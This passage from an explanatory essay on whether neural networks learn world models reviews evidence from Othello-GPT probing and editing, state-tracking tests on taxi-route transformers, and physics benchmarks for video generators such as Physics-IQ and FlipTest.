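Some of that accuracy is possible without tracking flips. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with a baseline that predicts the board from disc placement alone. Its figures imply that this baseline is right for about 80 per cent of squares. The linear black/white probe does worse, but the linear mine/yours probe closes 92 per cent of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. Othello-GPT's activity therefore carries information about the results of the flips.

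Yuan and Søgaard (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that the models learned similar board features and call this considerably stronger evidence that such networks learn the board. This similarity strengthens the case that the networks encode the board, but it doesn't show that they use that encoding to choose moves.

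### Why editing the board is stronger evidence

Editing a network's activity, as in the mug example, can test whether it uses the board it encodes.

Suppose Black is to move, A4 is empty, B4 holds a white disc and C4 a black one. Black can play A4 because that traps the disc on B4. The researchers then alter the network's activity until the probe reads B4 as black. If the network uses the encoded board, it should stop predicting A4, unless another line also makes that move legal. If the probe was reading information the network doesn't use, the edit should not have this effect.

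Li and colleagues made 1,000 edits of this kind, each changing one square. They compared the network's top N predictions with the N moves that were legal on the edited board. Each wrong prediction counts as two errors because it adds an illegal move and leaves out a legal one. The average was 2.68 errors per board without the edit and 0.12 with it, or about six wrong moves per hundred boards.

They repeated the test on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is especially useful because the network can't have memorised which moves go with those boards. Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a simpler edit, which adds a fixed direction to the network's activity. Adding a "mine" or "yours" direction reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and adding an "empty" direction to remove a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

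These edits show that the encoded board affects the next move. They had to cover several layers because later layers partly restored the original board from information the edit had missed. The experiments scored only the first move after the edit, so they don't show whether the network would keep using the altered board for the rest of a game.

### Why legal next moves are a weak test

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, devised a test that examines only a network's predictions. It applies to any world that is a deterministic finite automaton, meaning it has a finite set of states and fixed rules for which moves are legal in each state and where they lead. Othello and street maps are both examples.

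Their test is based on the Myhill-Nerode theorem from the 1950s. If no two states are duplicates, two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations, however long. A researcher can therefore test whether a network tracks the state by checking which continuations it allows.

A test case from a later paper by Vafa and colleagues shows why the continuations need to be long. An agent starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and can move left, stay or move right, but it can't move past either end.

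| Position | Legal next moves | Is "left, left" legal? | Is "right, right" legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay, right | no | yes |
| 2 | left, stay, right | no | yes |
| 3 | left, stay, right | yes | yes |
| 4 | left, stay, right | yes | no |
| 5 | left, stay | yes | no |

Positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same next moves, so a test of the next move alone cannot distinguish them. Testing sequences of two moves can, because "left, left" is illegal from 2 but legal from 3 and 4, and "right, right" is illegal from 4 but legal from 2 and 3.

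The usual test is even weaker, because it checks only whether the network's most likely move is legal. All the networks in the later paper scored 100 per cent on the five-position line, but a rule that always predicts "stay" would too, because staying is legal at every position.

The 2024 paper proves that a network has completely recovered the state structure if it predicts exactly the legal next moves after every possible history. A network that confuses position 2 with position 3 will eventually make a mistake, for instance after the agent steps left and reaches the end of the line. But a network can be nearly right about the next move without having nearly recovered the states. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A rule that ignores the board and picks a column at random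 is right in more than 99 per cent of states, because columns fill up only near the end.

### Compression and distinction

The 2024 test has two parts. A network counts as accepting a continuation if it gives each move a probability above a threshold, normally 1 per cent.

Compression tests whether the network treats two histories as equivalent when they lead to the same state. On the line, "right, stay" and "stay, right" both lead to position 2. The researchers sample 30 continuations that the network generates after one history and check whether it also accepts them after the other. The pair scores 1 if the network accepts all 30 and 0 otherwise. The compression score is the average over many pairs.

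Distinction tests whether the network separates histories that lead to different states. Take a history s₁ that leads to position 3 and another, s₂, that leads to position 2. Let B be the set of minimal continuations that are legal after s₁ but not after s₂, where minimal means that everything before the last move is legal after both. "Left, left" is in B. Let M be the corresponding set according to the network, using its own acceptances. Then

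recall = the share of B that the network accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂,

precision = the share of M that really is legal after s₁ and illegal after s₂.

A network that ignored its input would score perfectly on compression and zero on recall, so neither part is sufficient alone.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

To try the test on a real map, Vafa and colleagues built routes between the start and end points of 2014 New York taxi rides, using a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one transformer on 2.9 million shortest routes, another on 31 million routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and a third on 91 million random walks through the streets.

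All three produced valid routes between 96 and 99 per cent of the time for pairs of origins and destinations that they had not seen. The first found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time. Their scores on the tests were much less uniform:

| Training routes | Top next turn is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
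| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The researchers also drew the map that each transformer's routes implied. Their drawing program took 6,400 generated routes, used real streets wherever a route could follow them, and added a false street at the first impossible turn. It left out routes that it could not fit within limits on the length and number of streets. The map from the random-walk transformer included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. As a control, the researchers added random errors to correct routes, matching the transformer's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the number of errors alone doesn't explain the strange streets.

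The shortest-route transformer handled detours poorly. At each step, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced a transformer's turn with the legal turn it rated least likely, always leaving a way to reach the destination. When they replaced 1 per cent of turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route transformer fell from 99 to 66 per cent. When they replaced 10 per cent, it fell to 6 per cent. Its training sequences average about 40 tokens, so replacing 1 per cent of turns would affect only about a third of routes, and a single replacement was apparently enough to ruin most of those. The random-walk transformer still completed every route when 10 per cent of turns were replaced, and about half when 75 per cent were.

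The difference probably comes from the training data. Random walks contain every kind of turn, but shortest routes contain no wrong turns, so a forced turn puts the transformer trained on shortest routes in a situation that was absent from its training data.

### Whether the transformer lacks a map or loses its place

The scores for the first two transformers are hard to interpret because the test equates legal turns with likely ones. A good predictor of shortest routes should give a legal U-turn a very low probability, but the distinction test counts that as a failure to recognise that the turn is legal. With simulated traffic, the earlier part of a route also indicates which streets are congested, so two histories that reach the same intersection could justify different predictions. The detour results avoid this problem because an illegal turn is wrong whatever the traffic.

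The random-walk transformer's compression score of 0.50 may also make the model look worse than it is. A pair fails if one turn is rejected in any of 30 continuations. If the continuations average 50 turns, each pair involves 1,500 checks, and a disagreement on one turn in 2,000 would fail about half the pairs. The score depends on the threshold too. When Vafa and colleagues lowered the threshold from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, compression rose to 0.79, with distinction precision at 1.00 and recall at 0.97. Lowering it to 0.0001 per cent raised compression to 0.99, but recall fell to 0.11. No threshold they tried gave a perfect result, though 0.01 per cent came fairly close.

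*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) attributes part of the poor scores to localisation failures, in which the transformer loses track of its position along the route. The paper kept pairs of histories fixed and moved the destination further away, which made the continuations longer. Compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167 and illegal turns became more frequent, yet the correct shared intersection could still be read from both histories in 99.8 per cent of conditions.

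This could also explain the impossible streets. A driver with a perfect map who thinks she is one block further north than she is will describe turns that don't exist, and a program that takes her starting point as correct will draw false streets to fit them. The reconstructed maps therefore show that the routes were inconsistent, but not that the transformer encodes a distorted map. Under either explanation, the transformer is an unreliable route planner.

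Training can affect the two parts of the test differently. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) tried to make taxi transformers more consistent by training them to predict several tokens ahead. The models then treated histories with a shared future more alike, but distinction precision fell slightly. Adding another training method improved compression without this drop.

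### Othello-GPT passes one test and similar networks fail another

Othello-GPT did far better than the taxi transformers on the 2024 test. It scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for recall, and at least 96 per cent of its games remained valid at every rate of forced moves. A version that Li and colleagues had trained on human championship games scored 0.00 for compression and 0.27 for recall. Replacing 10 per cent of that version's moves with its least likely legal ones left only 1 per cent of its games valid.

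The 2025 inductive bias probe, which tests how a network extrapolates after fine-tuning, gave a less favourable result for networks trained on the same kind of random games. For a world with finitely many states, Vafa and colleagues give each state a random label, 0 or 1. As with the orbits, they fine-tune 100 copies of the network, here on 100 labelled histories each. With m_D(x) again standing for the prediction of a copy trained on set D, the two measures are

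respecting state (R-IB) = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | x and x′ lead to the same state),

distinguishing state (D-IB) = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | x and x′ lead to different states).

The researchers rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

| Network and task | Respecting state | Distinguishing state |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, five-position line | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, five-position line | 0.78 | 0.92 |
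| Transformer, Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Untrained transformer, Othello | 0.71 | 0.84 |

An LSTM is an older type of network that updates a running summary after each move, which suits it to tracking a position. The "untrained" transformer went through the same fine-tuning but had never learned to predict Othello moves.

Vafa and colleagues then asked what the networks were using if not the full state. They fine-tuned some of the networks to output the board, and found that even when the board was wrong, it often allowed the same legal moves as the true one. The networks had recovered enough of the board to list the next moves. The probe's scores are consistent with this. The transformer's score for distinguishing different boards was 0.63 when their legal moves differed and 0.46 when their legal moves were the same. On the line, too, the transformer was worse at separating positions 2, 3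 and 4, which share the same legal moves, than at separating positions whose legal moves differ.

### Why the two Othello results can both be right

The 2024 test measures whether an unchanged network tracks the board well enough to continue a game, while the 2025 probe measures whether copies of a network rely on the board when they learn something new from 100 examples. A network can do the first without the second, as the orbit experiments also suggested.

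The random labels make the probe particularly demanding. Othello-GPT encodes the board square by square, so a simple function of that encoding tends to give similar answers for boards that differ by one disc. This is sensible for most questions about a board, such as who is ahead, but it lowers the distinguishing score when each board has its own random label. A person who could see the board perfectly might make the same guesses.

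Other results in the 2025 paper suggest that the networks can reuse what they learned about the board. After fine-tuning to judge which colour had more discs, the transformer trained on Othello was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for the untrained one. It also did better on two other questions about where the discs were. But the untrained transformer had matched or beaten it on both of the probe's measures.

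Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better probe scores transfer better to these questions, and they report correlations of up to 0.97, but without signs. They report 0.96 for accuracy at judging whether Black has more discs along the edges. The scores they publish give a correlation of −0.96, so networks with higher probe scores did worse on that question. One untrained network accounts for much of this correlation, but the probe still isn't a reliable guide to how well these networks reuse the board.

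The 2024 test was easier for Othello than the near-perfect scores suggest. The researchers measured compression using boards that came up in more than one of 1,000 random games. Random games soon diverge, so most of those boards must come from the opening moves. They measured distinction by comparing random boards from the same stage of the game, which usually differ in many squares. Pairs of boards that differ by one disc would be a harder test.

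Part of the 2025 criticism still holds despite these objections. When the same moves played in two different orders lead to the same board, the fine-tuned copies should give both orders the same label. The respecting score of 0.70 shows that they often didn't, so they must have used details of the move order that don't affect the board.

### Many local rules or one algorithm

These tests don't show how Othello-GPT works out the board. A 2024 interim report on LessWrong, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, examined the model's individual neurons and found many rules that each apply to a small part of the board. One rule, roughly, is that if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule gives the wrong answer when B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers usually correct the error.

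The report also found neurons that respond to patterns of discs that make a particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and for 75.2 per cent of them, a single neuron in one of three later layers detected the pattern almost perfectly. Other neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played, which helps because corner squares are rarely legal early in a game. The report tentatively concludes that Othello-GPT uses only a collection of independent heuristics, though it could not rule out a more compact algorithm working alongside them.

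Consistent with this, Nanda and colleagues had found that from about the middle of the game, the network often determined the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board became readable. They suggest that simpler rules are enough once few squares remain empty. But editing the encoded board late in the game still changed the moves as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network was using the encoded board as well.

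Readers of the LessWrong report argued that a transformer of this size may have no better option than a mass of local checks. Updating the board after every move takes up to 60 sequential steps, but Othello-GPT has eight layers and can't feed the finished board from one move back into its early layers for the next. It has to work out many flips in parallel, so even an exact method might look like a mass of local checks.

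The heuristics don't contradict the editing experiments, since a network can compute a board from local rules and then use that board to choose its moves. But while a program that applies the rules of Othello is right in every position, a collection of local rules may fail in rare positions where several of them are wrong together. The report suggests this as a possible source of the 0.01 per cent of Othello-GPT's predictions that are illegal, but the researchers had not yet examined those errors.

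## Video generators and everyday physics

A list of Othello moves determines the whole board, but a photograph of a table leaves out much of the physical state, such as a ball's speed or a box's weight. Video generators must continue scenes from such photographs, and they learn from footage that contains no measurements of force or weight. Many of their videos look right, so researchers have had to find tests that distinguish a correct prediction from a realistic video.

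### How a generator continues a scene

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, describe a design modelled on OpenAI's Sora. It works by diffusion, which means turning random noise into a video step by step:

1. An encoder compresses each training video into a latent, which covers small patches of the image over short stretches of time.
2. The training program adds random noise to the latent, and a transformer learns to remove it. The transformer also receives the opening frames without noise.
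3. To continue a new scene, the program supplies the opening frames and fills the rest of the latent with noise. The transformer removes the noise over many steps.
4. A decoder turns the finished latent back into frames.

No step calculates a force or checks that energy stays constant. Any physics in the video has to come from what the transformer learned about which videos are likely. The noise is random, so the same photograph can lead to a different video each time, and a single video is one sample from a range of possible futures.

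Commercial generators usually take a text prompt as well, which makes it harder to tell what their videos show about learned physics. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple may fall in a video because the generator has modelled the scene, or only because the prompt mentioned falling.

### Why realism scores miss wrong futures

Fréchet Video Distance, a common measure, compares the statistics of a set of generated videos with those of a set of real ones. It doesn't check any generated video against what actually happened next. Other tests score each clip separately. *WorldModelBench* (2025), for example, gives a clip one point for each of five physical laws it follows, including that solid objects don't pass through each other and that nothing floats.

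Suppose a 20 cm cube sits at the edge of a desk. It stays put if its centre of mass is 3 cm inside the edge, but tips and falls if its centre of mass is 3 cm past the edge. If a video generator shows the cube motionless in both cases, both clips look realistic but the second is wrong. A judge who sees only that clip has to estimate the overhang to find the mistake, whereas anyone who compares the two clips can find it immediately, because the cube should fall in only one of them.

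### Simulated balls inside and outside the training range

Kang and colleagues trained generators from scratch on simulated two-dimensional videos, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. The simplest videos show a ball crossing the screen at constant speed, while others show two balls colliding or one ball falling in a curve. The generator received three frames, enough to determine the speed, and produced the rest of a 32-frame video. The researchers then measured each ball's speed from the pixels.

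For the ball at constant speed, a generator with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million videos, had an average speed error of 0.012 within the training range. This was close to the error of 0.010 found by measuring the true videos in the same way. Outside the training range, the generator's error was 0.427, about 36 times its error within that range. Larger networks and more training videos didn't reliably reduce the error outside the range.

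The generator only had to keep the ball's speed constant. To find out what it was doing instead, Kang and colleagues trained it on speeds between 2.5 and 4.0 (in the simulator's units) and tested it on slower balls. The generated balls tended to speed up towards the training range. When the training data also included mirrored videos, in which balls moved the other way, a slow ball occasionally reversed direction. The researchers conclude that the generator imitates similar training cases instead of applying a general rule.

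Another experiment illustrates underdetermination. All the balls in the training videos were red and all the squares were blue, so the videos fit both the rule that objects keep their shape and the rule that colour determines shape. In all 1,400 tests, the generator turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls. Similar comparisons showed that it preserved colour over size, size over velocity, and velocity over shape.

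The generators did much better within the range of their training data than outside it. When the training data contained only very slow and very fast balls, they shifted medium speeds towards one of the extremes, but they handled most medium speeds correctly when the gap between slow and fast was narrower. For collisions, errors stayed small when training examples surrounded the new pair of velocities.

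The generators also learned to handle new combinations of objects. Kang and colleagues used eight kinds of object, such as bars, jars and balls, which make 70 possible groups of four. When a generator had trained on six of these groups, human raters judged 67 per cent of its videos of unfamiliar groups physically implausible. When it had trained on 60 groups, they judged 10 per cent implausible. The researchers attribute the improvement to the variety of combinations, but each group came with 100,000 videos, so the larger training set also had ten times as much data.

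These generators were small and trained on videos of simple two-dimensional shapes. Commercial generators are trained on far more varied videos, so more everyday events should fall between examples in their training data. However, Kang and colleagues also found errors that more varied training data might not fix. When a ball was slightly too wide for a gap, the generator could produce a plausible video with the wrong outcome. Kang and colleagues suggest that images alone may not contain enough detail to predict such events.

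### Physics-IQ and its revised scores

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, tested commercial and research generators on Physics-IQ, their benchmark of 66 real experiments involving solids, fluids, light, heat and magnetism. They performed each experiment twice and filmed it from three angles. A generator receives either the first three seconds of a video or only the last frame of those three seconds, usually with a text description, and produces the next five seconds.

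To score a video, a program marks the pixels that change from one frame to the next and compares them with the pixels that change in the real recording. Their overlap is the area that changes in both videos divided by the area that changes in either. Three versions of this measure cover where things move, where and when they move, and where and how much they move. Since even two real performances differ slightly, the score divides each overlap by the overlap between the two real takes:

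score = average of (overlap with the real video / overlap between two real takes) − extra pixel error.

The pixel error is the amount by which the average squared difference between the generated video and the first take exceeds that between the two takes. A score of 100 per cent means that the generated video resembles the first take about as closely as the second take does.

In February 2025 Google's VideoPoet had the best score on the Physics IQ benchmark, 29.5 per cent, and Sora scored 10.0 per cent. The project page, *Physics IQ Benchmark*, concludes that visual realism does not imply physical understanding, though it reports more success with fluids than with solids. In the published version of the paper, Motamed and colleagues (2026) describe two opposing views that the benchmark is meant to test. The first is that predicting the next frame forces a model to learn physical principles.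 The second is that a model trained only on video has almost no way to separate correlation from causation, because it can't act on a scene and observe the effect. They conclude that models may be able to acquire some physical principles from observation alone, but that significant challenges remain.

*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) reports that the highest score on the original benchmark had since risen to 62.6 by June 2026. Part of the remaining gap comes from missing information rather than wrong physics. The leaderboard in Ecosyste.ms' *Physics-IQ* lists the generator Magi-1 at 56.0 per cent when it received several frames but 30.2 per cent when it received one. A single frame doesn't show how fast objects are moving, so a generator can follow the laws of motion and still put the ball in the wrong place.

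Rädsch and colleagues also found faults in the benchmark itself. Of its 198 test videos, 69 had unclear prompts, and 59 contained changes unrelated to the experiment, such as movements of the apparatus. With clearer prompts, OpenAI's Sora 2 improved from 12.7 to 25.3 on the original score, largely because its camera moved less. Results under the same model name varied even more by date. With the original prompts, Sora 2 scored 42.8 in a single run in October 2025 but averaged 12.7 over four runs in April 2026, so the score reflects more than physics.

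Their revised benchmark uses clearer prompts and cleaned recordings, and weights every experiment equally. They tested six generators, each starting from one frame, and the scores ranged from 25.3 (P-Video) to 34.8 (Grok Imagine Video). The order of the models changed considerably. Motamed and colleagues had found that the original rankings broadly matched human judgements, particularly where the generators differed a lot in quality, so the benchmark is more useful for telling good generators from bad ones than for ranking close competitors.

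### FlipTest's pairs, control steps and sweeps

Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Test*, designed their benchmark, FlipTest, around comparisons between nearly identical starting frames. Each task has a margin m that decides the outcome. For the cube on the desk, m is the distance of its centre of mass past the edge. The outcome is

y = 1 if m > 0, and y = 0 otherwise,

where 1 means that the event (here, falling) happens. Other tasks involve balls and pipes, rows of dominoes, seesaws, rings thrown at posts and water poured near a cup. The 1,680 frames form three sets:

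- **Minimal pairs.** There are 300 pairs, half from 10 simulated tasks and half from 15 real-world ones. The two frames of a simulated pair have margins of −δ and +δ, with the same camera and surroundings. A model solves the pair only if both of its videos show the correct outcome.
- **Control steps.** Another 600 simulated frames form groups of four, with margins of −3δ, −δ, +δ and +3δ. All three steps are the same size, but only the middle one changes the true outcome. The score is the share of middle steps on which the model's outcome changes, minus the share of outer steps on which it changes.
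- **Dense sweeps.** For 16 simulated scenes, 30 frames each cover a range of margins, most of them close to the boundary. They show how the chance that a model draws the event varies with m.

Luo and colleagues tested 11 models, including general video generators and models designed for robotics. Each model produced one video from a starting frame and a prompt that named both possible outcomes. Two vision-language models (language models that also accept images or video), Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, then judged which outcome the video showed, without access to the starting frame or the correct answer. For the minimal pairs, a video counted as correct only if both judges' answers matched the correct outcome, so unclear videos counted as wrong.

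The best model, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 31.3 per cent of the real pairs and 5.3 per cent of the simulated ones, an average of 18.3 per cent. No model did better on the simulated pairs. Tossing a coin for each frame would solve 25 per cent of pairs with two possible outcomes. Size and specialised training made little difference. Nvidia's Cosmos3-Super averaged 13.7 per cent and the smaller Cosmos3-Nano 10.7 per cent, while a version of Wan 2.2 trained for reasoning averaged 14.0 per cent, the same as the ordinary version.

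On the control steps, the difference between the two flip rates was between −0.07 and +0.07 for every video model, and not clearly different from zero for any of them. Gemini 3.6 Flash, answering in words from the same frames, changed its answer on 61 per cent of the middle steps and 15 per cent of the outer ones, a difference of +0.46.

The sweeps gave a similar result. Luo and colleagues ran them on three video generators and one image generator, and the chance of drawing the event was at most 0.06 higher on the side of the boundary where it should happen. For Gemini 4 Argon, which answered in words, the chance of predicting the event was 0.62 higher on that side. Gemini tended to predict the event slightly too early, but its answers depended on the margin.

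### What a score below chance means

A model that gives the same answer every time scores 0 per cent on minimal pairs, since it is always wrong about one of the two frames. More generally, a model that ignores the margin and shows the event with probability p gets both frames right with probability p(1 − p). This is highest, at 25 per cent, when p is 0.5, and a strong preference for either outcome lowers it, to 9 per cent when p is 0.9, for example. A score below 25 per cent is therefore expected from a model that ignores the margin, and doesn't mean that the model has the physics backwards.

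A model with inverted knowledge would often draw both outcomes but assign them to the wrong frames. Adding up the counts that Luo and colleagues publish for all 11 models shows that this seldom happened:

| Result for a pair | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes correct | 60 | 307 |
| Same outcome for both frames | 857 | 912 |
| Different outcomes, but wrong | 42 | 55 |
| Unclear, or the judges disagreed | 691 | 376 |
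| Total | 1,650 | 1,650 |

The table also shows that 25 per cent is too high an estimate of chance performance, because only 58 per cent of the simulated pairs and 77 per cent of the real pairs produced two clear videos. With as many pairs lost to unclear videos and disagreements, random guessing would solve about 15 per cent of the simulated pairs and 19 per cent of the real ones. Two of the real tasks also have three possible outcomes, which lowers chance slightly further. The models solved 3.6 per cent of the simulated pairs and 18.6 per cent of the real pairs, so on real scenes they did about as well as random guessing.

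On real scenes, though, when a model drew different outcomes for the two frames, it was right 307 times and wrong 55 times, while random changes would be right about half the time. The models therefore respond to something in the real frames that is related to the outcome, even though they usually draw the same outcome for both. On simulated scenes they were right 60 times and wrong 42 times, which is much weaker evidence.

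The difference may come from how Luo and colleagues made the real scenes. Only 59 of the 300 real frames come from filmed events. The other 241 are edited photographs, or stills that the researchers staged or generated, so no recording exists of what would have happened next. Some tasks also depend more on familiar visual cues, such as whether a brush has paint on it, than on fine measurement. The models averaged 52.7 per cent on whether one cup fits inside another, their best task, and 4.5 per cent on objects at the edge of a desk. The 307 correct pairs are good evidence that the models can use visible cues, but weaker evidence that they track a physical margin.

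### How honest uncertainty would score

A model might also fail a pair because it gives both outcomes a substantial probability, which a good model could reasonably do if a cube is almost perfectly balanced. With one video per frame, FlipTest records only one draw from those probabilities.

Suppose a model's event probabilities are 10, 30, 70 and 90 per cent at the four margins of a control group. The chance that its outcome changes between two frames with event probabilities p and q is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). This is 0.58 for the middle step and 0.34 for each outer step, a difference of +0.24. On the minimal pair at −δ and +δ, the model gets each frame right 70 per cent of the time, so it solves the pair 49 per cent of the time.

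| Model | Pairs solved | Middle minus outer flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always draws the same outcome | 0% | 0 |
| Ignores the margin, draws the event 90% of the time | 9% | 0 |
| Ignores the margin, draws the event 50% of the time | 25% | 0 |
| Uncertain near the boundary, as above | 49% | +0.24 |
| Always right | 100% | +1 |

So genuine uncertainty about the outcome would lower the scores, but not to the levels that Luo and colleagues found. A model that gives the correct outcome at least a 50 per cent chance in each frame, and samples from those probabilities, should solve at least 25 per cent of pairs with clear videos.

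The calculation changes if a generator produces its most likely outcome more often than that outcome's probability implies. A model that gave falling a 10 per cent chance in one frame and 40 per cent in the other would then tend to show a motionless cube both times, even though its predictions reflected the difference between the frames. Generating 20 videos from each frame would help to distinguish such a model from one whose predictions don't depend on the margin, unless the first model produced its most likely outcome every time.

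Uncertainty doesn't explain the failures on the easiest pairs well, however. In the clearest cube pair, the 20 cm cube overhangs the edge by 5.5 cm in one frame and 14.5 cm in the other, so its centre of mass is 4.5 cm inside the edge in the first and 4.5 cm past it in the second. A person could tell these frames apart by eye, but none of the 11 models solved any of the 15 cube pairs. The flat results across the sweeps also count against uncertainty, because a model that was unsure only near the boundary should do better further away.

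The prompts could be part of the problem. In the cube prompt, the cube "either stays put on the tabletop or tips over the edge", depending on how far it overhangs. Mentioning the overhang, which determines the outcome, should help a model that can use the hint. But video captions normally describe what happens, not two possible outcomes, so a generator trained on captions may handle such a prompt badly. This is worth testing because clearer prompts had a large effect on Sora 2.

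### Perception, dynamics and rendering

Luo and colleagues divided the task into three stages to find out where the models go wrong. Perception means extracting the state from the picture, dynamics means working out what that state leads to, and rendering means drawing the result. A video generator does all three in one network, so the researchers compared it with systems that skip a stage or carry it out separately.

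To test whether the models could render the correct outcome, the researchers stated it in the prompt. Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 then solved 73.7 per cent of pairs, up from 18.3 per cent, and every other model also improved. Gemini can evidently render most of the outcomes it fails to predict.

Some of the remaining failures are judging errors rather than rendering errors. A single judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored these videos. In a separate check of 600 videos, Gemini 3.6 Flash agreed with human labels on 79 per cent. If a judge misjudged one video in ten, even a flawless generator would score only about 81 per cent on pairs.

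To bypass rendering, the researchers asked Gemini 4 Argon to predict the outcome in words. They also tested versions of it with tools. The Measure agent wrote Python programs to measure distances in the picture and then reasoned about the result. The Simulation agent also rebuilt the scene in a physics simulator.

| System | Real pairs solved |
|---|---|
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | 31.3% |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, told the outcome | 86.7% |
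| Gemini 4 Argon, answering directly | 87.3% |
| Measure agent | 93.3% |
| Simulation agent | over 91% |

Measurement mattered most near the boundary. On the sweep frames closest to it, Gemini's direct answers were right only 38 per cent of the time, mostly because it repeated the same kind of mistake, such as predicting that blocks at rest on a slope would slide. The Measure agent made three errors across all 480 sweep frames. Running the simulator changed the Simulation agent's answer in only 4 of 761 cases. Kang and colleagues had worried that images might not contain enough detail to settle close cases. The images of these scenes did contain enough, although an agent typically took about ten minutes to extract it from each frame.

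Luo and colleagues conclude that video models fail mainly at reading the state. Their experiments show that the main problem comes before rendering, but don't separate perception from dynamics inside a video model. The agents handled the physics easily once they had the measurements, but they were built on a language model that had presumably been trained on a lot of text about levers and falling objects. A video generator might encode the overhang accurately and then fail to use it. An editing experiment like those on Othello-GPT could distinguish these possibilities by changing the encoded overhang and checking whether the cube falls.

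The difference affects how to repair the models. If the generator never extracts the overhang, it may need a more precise encoder or training on minimal pairs, which Luo and colleagues suggest as a possible remedy. If it extracts the overhang but doesn't use it, a more precise encoder won't help. Their other proposal applies in either case. An agent measures the scene, a simulator or other program calculates the outcome, and the video model draws it.

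### The evidence in the generators' favour

Other researchers are more optimistic. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Wiedemer, Li and colleagues argue that video generators such as Google's Veo 3 can do visual tasks "zero-shot", meaning without specific training for them. Rädsch and colleagues cite that work as an example of using generators as general solvers of visual tasks. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) gives the more physical example of a basketball bouncing down a flight of stairs, which Veo 3 can generate with realistic gravity, momentum and deformation on impact.

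Such abilities are evidence that a generator can apply what it learned from films to a new kind of problem, which takes more than copying its training videos. This is compatible with FlipTest's results, because many visual tasks don't depend on a precise margin. A basketball can bounce down the stairs in many realistic ways, any of which would satisfy the prompt, whereas the starting frame in FlipTest allows only one outcome.

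Newer generators have also done well on some measured tests. 机器之心's *Einsia AI发布世界模型终极大考！直面「物理规律理解」，最高仅57分* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a benchmark called World Models' Last Exam in Physics. It has 40 tasks, and a program measures quantities such as angles, periods and positions directly from the generated videos. For two pendulums of lengths L₁ and L₂, for example, the periods T₁ and T₂ of small swings should satisfy

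(T₁/T₂)² = L₁/L₂.

A 20 per cent error in this relation scores 50 out of 100 on that measure. The overall score weights such measurements at 85 per cent and the video's coherence at 15 per cent. If coherence falls below 80, the measurements don't count.

The best of eight generators, Seedance 2.5, averaged 57.76. It scored 95.61 on a task in which floating ice melts and the water level should stay the same, while no other generator scored above 15. MiniMax H3 scored zero because its ice didn't melt, so at least one of those failures had little to do with water levels.

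Free fall was harder for the models, whose average scores were 98.75 for coherence and 13.88 for physics. In two examples, from Seedance and Wan, the ball fell at a nearly constant speed. A ball dropped from rest should fall four times as far in twice the time, and this holds even if the video plays in slow motion.

The prompt in this benchmark specifies the event, such as a ball falling, so the generator only has to draw it correctly and doesn't have to predict it. FlipTest's judges record which outcome occurs and not how the object moves, so they would accept a cube that left the desk at constant speed. The 73.7 per cent that Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 achieved when told the outcome therefore measures how often it draws the right event, and the motion in those videos could still be wrong.

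## Surprise at impossible events

FlipTest can only score an outcome that a model draws or describes. Researchers can avoid this requirement by showing a network a finished video and measuring how badly it predicts each moment. The idea comes from experiments on infants, who can't draw or describe what they expect.

### How psychologists test infants

In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-old infants a screen that swung up from the table through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. They repeated this until the infants lost interest, then put a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen hid the box as it rose, then stopped when it reached the box. In the impossible event, it swung through the full 180 degrees as if the box were gone. The infants looked longer at the impossible event. The researchers concluded that the infants expected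 the hidden box to still exist and to block the screen.

In the violation-of-expectation method, psychologists show infants a possible event and an impossible one and compare how long they look at each. The two events must match in every respect except the violation, because infants also look longer at things that are new, bright or moving.

### From looking time to prediction error

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied the method to V-JEPA, a network from Meta. The last four letters stand for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a design that predicts the latent of a missing part of the input instead of its pixels. Training works as follows:

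1. The training program hides large blocks of a clip that lasts up to three seconds.
2. An encoder turns the visible part into a latent, and a second network, the predictor, estimates the latent of the hidden part from it.
3. Another encoder processes the whole clip and supplies the target latent for the hidden part.
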